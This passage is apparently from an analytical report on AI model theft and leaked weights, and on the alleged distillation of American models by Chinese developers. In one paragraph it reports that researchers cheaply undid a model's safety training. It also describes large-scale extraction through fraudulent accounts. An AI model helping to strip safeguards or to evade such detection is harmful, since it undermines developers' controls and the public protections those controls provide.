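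On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Rosen (2026) reported in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* that Chhabria thought the guideline range of zero to six months was too low for such a serious offence.

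Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals. An appeals court could restore the jury's verdict.

The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus on 19 October. It said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from," significant theft of trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department acted under a 2022 intellectual property law that does not require a prior court conviction. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the entry for one MiraclePlus fund. The entry blocks the fund's property and forbids all transactions with it except the import of goods. China's commerce ministry replied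 that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Did Ding build anything?

There is no public evidence that Ding gained anything from the documents he took. Prosecutors did not show that he sent them to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. His lawyers noted that Judge Chhabria had earlier found that Ding never used them to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported.

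At the trial, prosecutors said the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. An expert for the defence found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. The expert's claim seems too strong, because a capable team could at least have learned from the documents which of Google's methods worked. But Zhisuan had neither such a team nor the chips. At the prices of the time, $300,000 would have bought about ten of Nvidia's best AI chips, and Ding was promising a system with tens of thousands.

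Google's methods were also hard to transfer. A recruiter had relayed one Chinese company's concern that Google's engineers might not adapt well to other firms because Google built most of its infrastructure itself.

The theft therefore probably saved China's AI developers no time. The documents still had value. Huawei, for example, designs its own AI chips and has thousands of engineers who could have compared Google's solutions with theirs. Ding seems to have raised what money he did because he worked at Google and exaggerated his job there, neither of which required stolen files.

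### Other thefts of AI secrets

In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems in which the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker's location is not public, so we can't say whether the secrets crossed a border, and nobody has publicly connected them with a rival's product.

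The disputes between OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, involve only American companies. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI claimed that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. That is hard to believe in OpenAI's case, because its models were already about as good as Grok.

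xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired away employees to get at source code and at xAI's methods of building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told the employees to steal anything, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there. The ruling tested what xAI had written in its complaint and did not decide what the employees took.

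Older cases about self-driving cars show more of what happened afterwards. Google's sister company Waymo accused Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left to run Uber's self-driving project, of downloading 14,000 files. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one document and later received a presidential pardon. Uber handed the project to another company in 2020, while Waymo went on to run a commercial taxi service. The lawsuit, a fatal accident and heavy losses all contributed to the failure of Uber's project, and any help it got from Waymo's files was not enough to prevent that.

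In one of the car cases, the FBI arrested Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer, at San Jose airport in 2018 as he was leaving for China, where he planned to join the carmaker Xpeng. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets from Apple's car project. As with Ding, the arrest came before anyone could see whether the files would help.

Companies also give secrets away by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and users around the world copied it within hours. The code showed competitors how Anthropic had arranged instructions and tools around its model, but it did not include the model itself.

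### What people did with leaked weights

Leaked weights already work, so they can help people who couldn't act on a leaked document. The clearest test was the 2023 leak of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta announced the models that February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later, someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan.

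Within another week the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Three days after that, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of the same model that they had trained to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The training took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours. Meta had used 82,432 chip-hours to train the original model, more than 3,000 times as many.

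University researchers could get LLaMA from Meta, so we can't attribute Alpaca to the leak. The leak mattered more to people whom Meta would not have approved, including companies and hobbyists. It also made the weights available in every country at once. In China, Yiming Cui and colleagues added 20,000 Chinese tokens to LLaMA's vocabulary and trained it further on Chinese text. They published only their changes, which users had to combine with a copy of Meta's weights they had obtained elsewhere.

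The largest LLaMA took about three weeks to train on 2,048 chips, and Meta's researchers estimated that developing the whole family had kept that many chips busy for about five months. The leak might therefore have saved a rival with an equal cluster up to five months, or less if the rival had learned from Meta's published paper how to avoid some of the experiments. In July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released a better family, Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially.

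LLaMA was not at the frontier when it leaked, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days later. The leading Chinese developers later trained their own models from scratch. DeepSeek's first general language model largely followed LLaMA's design, but DeepSeek did not need the leaked weights to copy it because Meta had published the design. In an internal memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that Meta was the main winner because so many outsiders were now improving its model for free.

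In January 2024 an anonymous user posted another model online under the name Miqu. Within days, other users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, because its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy was slightly degraded because its weights were stored with fewer digits. Users converted it to a format they could train, then blended it with other models to make dozens of variants, mostly for conversation and fiction. In April Meta released Llama 3, which users could download legally. Its 70-billion-weight version did better on standard tests, so the leaked model had given its users an advantage for less than three months.

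Mensch also revealed that Mistral had made the model by training Llama 2 further. A company that has someone else's weights can build on them instead of starting from random numbers. Mistral had obtained Llama 2 lawfully, but the technique would work just as well on stolen weights.

Both of these leaks began with people the developer had given access to. In October 2022, by contrast, hackers broke into NovelAI, a small American company that sells AI-generated stories and images. The company confirmed the breach, and the files that appeared online included its image models. Enthusiasts mixed these with other models, and many of the following year's popular anime-style image models seem to descend from them. So hackers have stolen a closed model's weights at least once, though not from a frontier language model developer.

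No theft from such a developer has been confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The owner may not notice a theft, because copying weights leaves the originals in place, or may notice and keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about its 2023 intrusion. Users might recognise a stolen model if a company offered it to the public, as they recognised Mistral's, but a government could use one privately without that risk.

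### What stolen weights would give a rival

A rival with stolen weights could run the model immediately, without paying the developer or following its rules. It could also adapt the model to its own language or purposes and remove restrictions the developer had trained into it. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing.

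The rival could also use the stolen model to train another. Developers who distil a model through its public service usually see only its output text, and the provider can ban them. Someone who holds the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone, and can run as many queries as their chips allow.

A rival could train the stolen model further, as Mistral did with the openly released Llama 2, and might improve it a good deal. But the rival would still need its own data and methods to build a larger or differently designed successor.

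It would also need chips to serve customers. Take the model with 100 billion weights that would require ten weeks on a cluster performing 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. If each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that cluster has about 3,300 chips. Running the finished model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so one chip can process

3 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 1,500 tokens a second

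or about 130 million a day. Ten million people who each used 20,000 tokens a day would keep about 1,500 chips busy, and the rival would need more for the busiest hours. It would have avoided ten weeks of training on 3,300 chips, but would still need nearly half that number permanently to offer the model to ten million people. Real chips often process fewer tokens than this, because they spend much of their time moving data.

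Private use takes far less computing power. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, 100 chips could run about 3,000 copies continuously. An intelligence service could use them to search documents or write software, and an AI company could use them for its own research.

### Stolen models that can do research

In the earlier cases, copiers with few skilled people of their own got little from what they stole. That pattern could weaken when the stolen item is a model that can do research, because the model partly replaces the experienced researchers the copiers lack.

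The gain can be put in a simple formula. Suppose a rival is T months away from building an equally capable model itself, and that the stolen one makes its research m times as fast as its own models would. The speed-up is then

T × (1 − 1/m)

A rival 12 months behind would save four months if m were 1.5, and eight months if m were 3. If its own models were nearly as useful as the stolen one, so that m was 1.1, it would save about one month. The stolen model is therefore most valuable to a rival that is far behind but has the engineers and chips to use it. Good models that anyone can download make a theft less valuable, because the rival could make more progress without stealing.

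The formula probably overstates the gain for a rival that is short of chips. Three thousand assistants can propose many more experiments than a small cluster can run, and every chip that runs the assistants is unavailable for experiments. The owner also still has its model, and will usually have a better one within months. If the newer models speed up the owner's research even more, a theft could save the rival half a year and still leave it further behind.

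## How much do Chinese developers gain by training on American models' outputs?

Training on American models' outputs gives Chinese developers a cheap way to start teaching their models a new skill. In experiments, this method, called distillation, has brought smaller models close to the performance of the stronger models they learned from in areas such as mathematics, where a computer can check the results. But nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to any leading Chinese model. Three US agencies call it the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' work, but the public evidence does not show this. The evidence is especially thin for DeepSeek, the best known of the six.

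### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave the technique its name in 2015. They wanted to pass what a large model had learned, the "teacher", to a smaller "student" that would be cheaper to run. A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more. If p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

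L = −T² Σ_i p_i log q_i

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The factor T² keeps the adjustments about the same size at different temperatures. Developers often add a second term that rewards the student for predicting the correct answer.

Suppose that after the words "The doctor told her to", the teacher gives "rest" a probability of 0.6, "wait" 0.3 and "eat" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over other words. At a temperature of 1, the loss is 1.13, and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student can learn the teacher's probability for each of the three words from this one position.

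The customer of a paid service usually gets only the text. A distiller therefore sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers, throws out the ones that fail some check, and fine-tunes the student to predict what is left, one token at a time:

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t)

Here y_t is the token the teacher wrote at position t, and q(y_t) is the probability the student assigned to it, given the question and the answer so far. In the example, the student would train only on "rest", or whichever word the teacher picked. Over many samples, "wait" would appear 30 percent of the time, and the average loss would equal that of the original method at a temperature of 1.

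Some researchers prefer to call this second method imitation, or training on synthetic data. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Hinton's method cannot be used through a service that hides the probabilities.

A developer can also use a stronger model to clean training data, invent practice tasks or grade the student model's attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts all of these as distillation. A grade may be a single word, so the number of tokens a company collected is a poor guide to how much it gained from grading.

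### What Anthropic and the US government allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges concerned programming, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs without permission.

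Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others with senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the new model's answers were worth having, but the switch doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's own model.

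A larger accusation followed in June. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thought such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed American models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had each allegedly distilled. The agencies did not publish the number of exchanges per company or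 the records behind their findings.

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The report's headline figure is at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude by four companies, though the four minimums it lists add up to 45.35 million. All four come from Anthropic's two disclosures. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts, so its report does not confirm them.

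Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it cited their campaigns as a reason for stricter export controls on chips. But it can see account records that outsiders can't, and inventing them would be a considerable risk. It is more likely that Anthropic may have counted some ordinary work as distillation. The three agencies write that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code to develop software. Anthropic says it can distinguish distillation from ordinary use by the huge number of near-identical requests, but it has not published an error rate.

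Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) provides the best evidence from outside the American companies and government. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the same.

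A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive question. The documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs. However, the examples Reuters describes, which the researchers published openly, mostly involve small or specialised models and don't show how the companies trained their best ones.

### How the accused replied

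China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry's spokesperson describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Neither ministry discussed the particular models on the agencies' list. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the six companies was known to have responded to the details by 10 September either.

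The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic describes it as legitimate and says that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, a start-up in San Francisco, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Moonshot had released K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could do this lawfully. The dispute is mainly about permission, which matters to the developer that paid to build the original model but doesn't affect how much another model improves by training on its outputs.

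Chinese officials were slightly more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitment.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers defended Moonshot the same month, after American officials accused it of building Kimi K3 on stolen technology. The researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also cited K3's technical innovations. Technical innovations don't rule out distillation, since a company can redesign its model and still fine-tune it on another model's outputs.

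### Do the release dates fit?

NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek used those two names for several versions, and GPT-5 was not the only listed model to come out after the first ones:

| Period | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | |
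| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | New versions of V3 (March) and R1 (May) |
| July and August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 (August) |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp (September) |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not OpenAI model names. The first may be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models could have contributed to the versions of V3 and R1 that made DeepSeek famous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, well after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly distilled it.

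The agencies also leave out o1, the OpenAI model that R1 most resembled. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have provided ordinary answers for training R1, but unlike o1, neither was trained to reason at length before answering.

The agencies' claims about the other companies have similar problems. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and people were already arguing about K3's origins by 23 July. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because there was so little time between the two. Six weeks may still have been enough for Moonshot to use some of Fable 5's answers in the last stages of fine-tuning.

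OpenAI released the weights of GPT-oss-20b, one of Moonshot's alleged sources, under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs. The agencies may have listed every American model they found a company using, whether or not the use was improper and whichever version of its own model the company used it for. That would explain the dates, but also make the list much weaker evidence about how the companies built any particular model.

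### How much text did the companies collect?

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. If each produced 2,000 tokens of usable text, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would come to about 58 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in its first and longest stage, so Alibaba's haul would equal

58 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion = 0.4 percent

of that. But distillers mostly use a teacher's answers for fine-tuning, which takes far less text. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's smaller relatives on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts these at around 4 billion tokens:

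| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 billion | 14 times as much |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 6.5 times as much |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 1.7 times as much |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 8 percent as much |

The 2,000 tokens per exchange are an assumption. Lambert used 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects, which would multiply every figure by 5 to 12.5. That range may suit long programming sessions better, but part of each exchange would then be files and instructions that the company itself had supplied.

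Volume alone doesn't show how useful the answers were. A few billion tokens of good programming sessions might improve a model more than a hundred times as much ordinary web text would, and a developer might also discard most of what it collected. But the companies' reported counts differ greatly. CNAS argues that even a third of the exchanges reported in February would far exceed R1's fine-tuning data, though DeepSeek had less than 1 percent of them. Lambert thinks so few would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and that a small team may have collected them without much of the company knowing.

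The 150,000 requests from DeepSeek are only those to Claude that Anthropic detected. DeepSeek may have sent far more requests to OpenAI's or Google's models, so this figure is not an upper limit on its distillation.

### The disputed origins of DeepSeek-R1

Within days of R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. It repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026, but has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge the claim. According to Interconnects, OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of obtaining the reasoning that o1 normally hides from users.

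DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper on R1. It wrote that the first stage of V3's training, which R1 also builds on, had used web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not added such answers deliberately. Either those pages or deliberate distillation would explain why V3 sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT.

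DeepSeek has better evidence in a sister model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek's engineers gave the V3 base model mathematics and programming problems and rewarded it for correct answers, without supplying worked solutions to imitate. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. V3 might still have learned from o1 outputs on the web, so DeepSeek also tried the method on a small Alibaba model released before o1. That model then scored well above GPT-4o on the same exam.

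R1 itself began with several thousand worked examples, and outsiders can't check where all of them came from. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. But he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without those outputs. They may have made R1 better or quicker to finish, but DeepSeek did not need them for its main result.

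The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure certainly leaves out a lot. DeepSeek's own report on V3 says that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. But distilled data would not have added much. Suppose DeepSeek had bought all 4 billion tokens of R1's fine-tuning data at o1's list price of $60 per million:

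4,000 × $60 = $240,000

This is about 4 percent of $5.6 million. The agencies' objection is more persuasive if they mean the money American companies spent developing the models, none of which a distiller has to pay.

### How close can a student get to its teacher?

In 2023 the usual answer was "not much". *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describes fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge and programming showed that the training had barely narrowed the gap with ChatGPT. The models had picked up its confident style but little of its ability. Adding more imitation data hardly improved them, but using a stronger base model did.

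The experiment used weaker base models than any leading developer would now start from, and short answers rather than long worked solutions. Less than two years later, DeepSeek's comparison in the R1 paper got a very different result. Its engineers trained two copies of a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method they had used for R1-Zero. They fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 examples, mostly R1's own solutions, without any reinforcement learning.

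| Percent correct | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation produced better scores on every test and took far less computing power. It brought the student's scores most of the way to those of a teacher with about twenty times as many weights. Much smaller students did worse, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 percent on the AIME.

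Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek could use the teacher model's probabilities here, but the paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. An outside customer could therefore use the same method, but without the full reasoning that DeepSeek had from R1, because the leading American developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

Training on a model's outputs helps more when they include its hidden reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (May 2026) tested this with a small Llama model of 3 billion weights as the student, and GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as teachers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student got 3 percent right after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on a teacher's worked solutions. Summaries of the reasoning also improved the student's results, but less than the full version did.

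On MATH, a test of harder problems, the student model improved only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same model scores higher, at about 78 percent on GSM8K and 48 percent on MATH. The experiment shows that a student model can learn a lot from worked solutions, but a few of them can't replace a developer's full fine-tuning process.

A student model can learn a narrow skill more completely. Together AI, which sells training services, noticed that a Qwen model with 27 billion weights replied in Thai when users asked for Lao. The company's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes how its engineers trained the model on Lao translations by the much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro. The student reached 93 percent of the teacher's score and could still write Thai.

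Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation could let a developer get close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size while using a sixth as many training tokens. Olmo 3 had other improvements too, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. It also warns that distilled models tend to do better on popular tests than in general use. Most of the known gains are in mathematics, science questions and programming, so there is little evidence for estimating the effect on broad abilities.

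### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student that copies every answer will copy the teacher's mistakes as well. But a developer can do better by checking the answers first. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60 percent of the time. If the developer asks for four solutions to each problem and keeps only correct ones, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.4⁴ = 97 percent

The student then trains on correct solutions to nearly all of the problems, even though its teacher gets four in ten wrong on a single try. This works only where the developer can easily check answers, and it adds nothing for problems the teacher never solves.

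Some models trained on another model's outputs have outperformed it. In November 2024, the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers whose work Reuters reviewed trained a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on answers from o1, and it narrowly beat o1-preview on the AIME. They nevertheless warned that relying on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

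Reinforcement learning can improve a student model further. In March 2025, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which had the same number of weights as the student in DeepSeek's comparison. It scored 79.5 percent on the 2024 AIME, almost the same as R1. Alibaba credited large-scale reinforcement learning, applied to a model that had already learned from some examples. It did not say where those examples came from, so the earlier training may have been distillation. But the result suggests that DeepSeek's first copy of Qwen did worse partly because its reinforcement learning stopped too early or began with too little prior training.

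In this kind of training, a model has to learn from its own attempts, because answers from elsewhere seldom contain the mistakes it makes. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) measured the difference on long tasks in five areas. A student model could get advice from a stronger model during training but not during the test, and its developers could not see the stronger model's weights or probabilities. The student succeeded at 52.1 percent of the tasks after learning only from its own unaided successes, 55.4 percent after imitating the stronger model's replies, and 59.8 percent when the developers used the advice to score the student's own attempts.

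So access to a stronger model can help with later stages of training as well as the first. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest models much in these later stages, because the answers cost too much and models are unreliable graders. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, but the number of exchanges was small.

Developers also can't distil a model until they can use it, which limits how far distillation can take them. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models. Anthropic warned in its June letter that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, but it had given only selected organisations access to that model. Alibaba would have had to distil a weaker Claude model and close the remaining gap with its own training.

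### Is distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' development, "not a supplement" to it. A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

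CNAS makes a better argument, that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" by distilling on this scale if it did not help them. It very likely does help, but it costs so little that it could be worthwhile without being essential. At the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for its mid-range models' output in 2025, 58 billion tokens would cost about $900,000. Even a slight improvement would justify that expense for a company of Alibaba's size.

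CNAS also cites people in China. A researcher at Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread. Both know the industry from inside, but neither put a figure on what distillation contributes. Other signs are easy to misread. A Chinese model that identifies itself as Claude was probably trained on Claude's outputs, but those outputs may have come from the web. Researchers who compare models' word choices have concluded that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such comparisons, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

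A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra argues the opposite in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). The researcher says that a stronger model's answers give the student model a good start, but that reinforcement learning then produces the large gains. On this view, the hard parts are building varied practice tasks, stopping the model from cheating on them and checking its answers reliably, and a company must learn to do these itself. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so the researcher has practical experience of the method but a reason to defend it.

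Lambert likewise thinks distillation matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He expects it to help most when a model enters a field where American developers are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Even there, the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of open models have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and nobody fully understands why.

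SCSP's own chart also gives little support to the idea that Chinese developers caught up mainly through distillation. Of the six dates it shows, January 2025 had the smallest gap between American and Chinese models, and that was before the reported campaigns by Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba.

A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data. Indirect evidence comes from considering what Chinese developers would do if they lost access to American models. They would need other sources of worked solutions, which American developers spend billions of dollars a year paying experts to write. China's industry for such work is less developed, which CNAS takes as a sign that Chinese AI companies depend on distillation. The Zyphra researcher sees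 it as a sign that distillation is cheaper, and expects Chinese companies to hire their own experts if they have to. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also argues that a cut-off would be only a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent developers more than companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have plenty of their own data.

The second view seems more likely for mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well and developers can already distil from good open models. It is less certain for skills that only the newest American models have. A cut-off would also be hard to enforce completely, because a company whose model had gained such a skill could release the weights, and the others could then distil from that model instead of an American one.

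## How much of a lead in frontier AI rests on secrets, and how much on computing power?

Computing power explains most of the improvement in the best language models from 2023 to early 2025. A lead also depends on methods. If a rival learned a secret method that tripled what it could do with its chips, it could save roughly five months to a year. Most estimates in 2026 put the best Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best American ones. We can't yet tell how much of that lag comes from American secrets and how much from American chips.

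### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested whether leading developers have methods that their rivals lack. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and estimated its training compute as 6 × N × D. They then fitted the equation

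ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ(t) + ν(j) + ε

- y is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which allows for the fact that scores can't rise above 100 percent.
- C is training compute, and β is the gain from having ten times as much of it.
- δ(t) is the same for every model from a given period, so it captures methods that had spread through the industry. There are three periods.
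- ν(j) is the same for every model from a given developer. It captures what that developer did better or worse than others, which the researchers call its "secret sauce".
- ε is whatever is left, such as how a developer tuned a particular model.

The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's log-odds by 0.79. A model that scores 50 percent has log-odds of 0, so its score would rise to 69 percent.

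Dividing the other effects by β converts them into amounts of computing. The effect for the last period, which began in July 2024, is 0.692, and

10^(0.692 / 0.789) = 7.5

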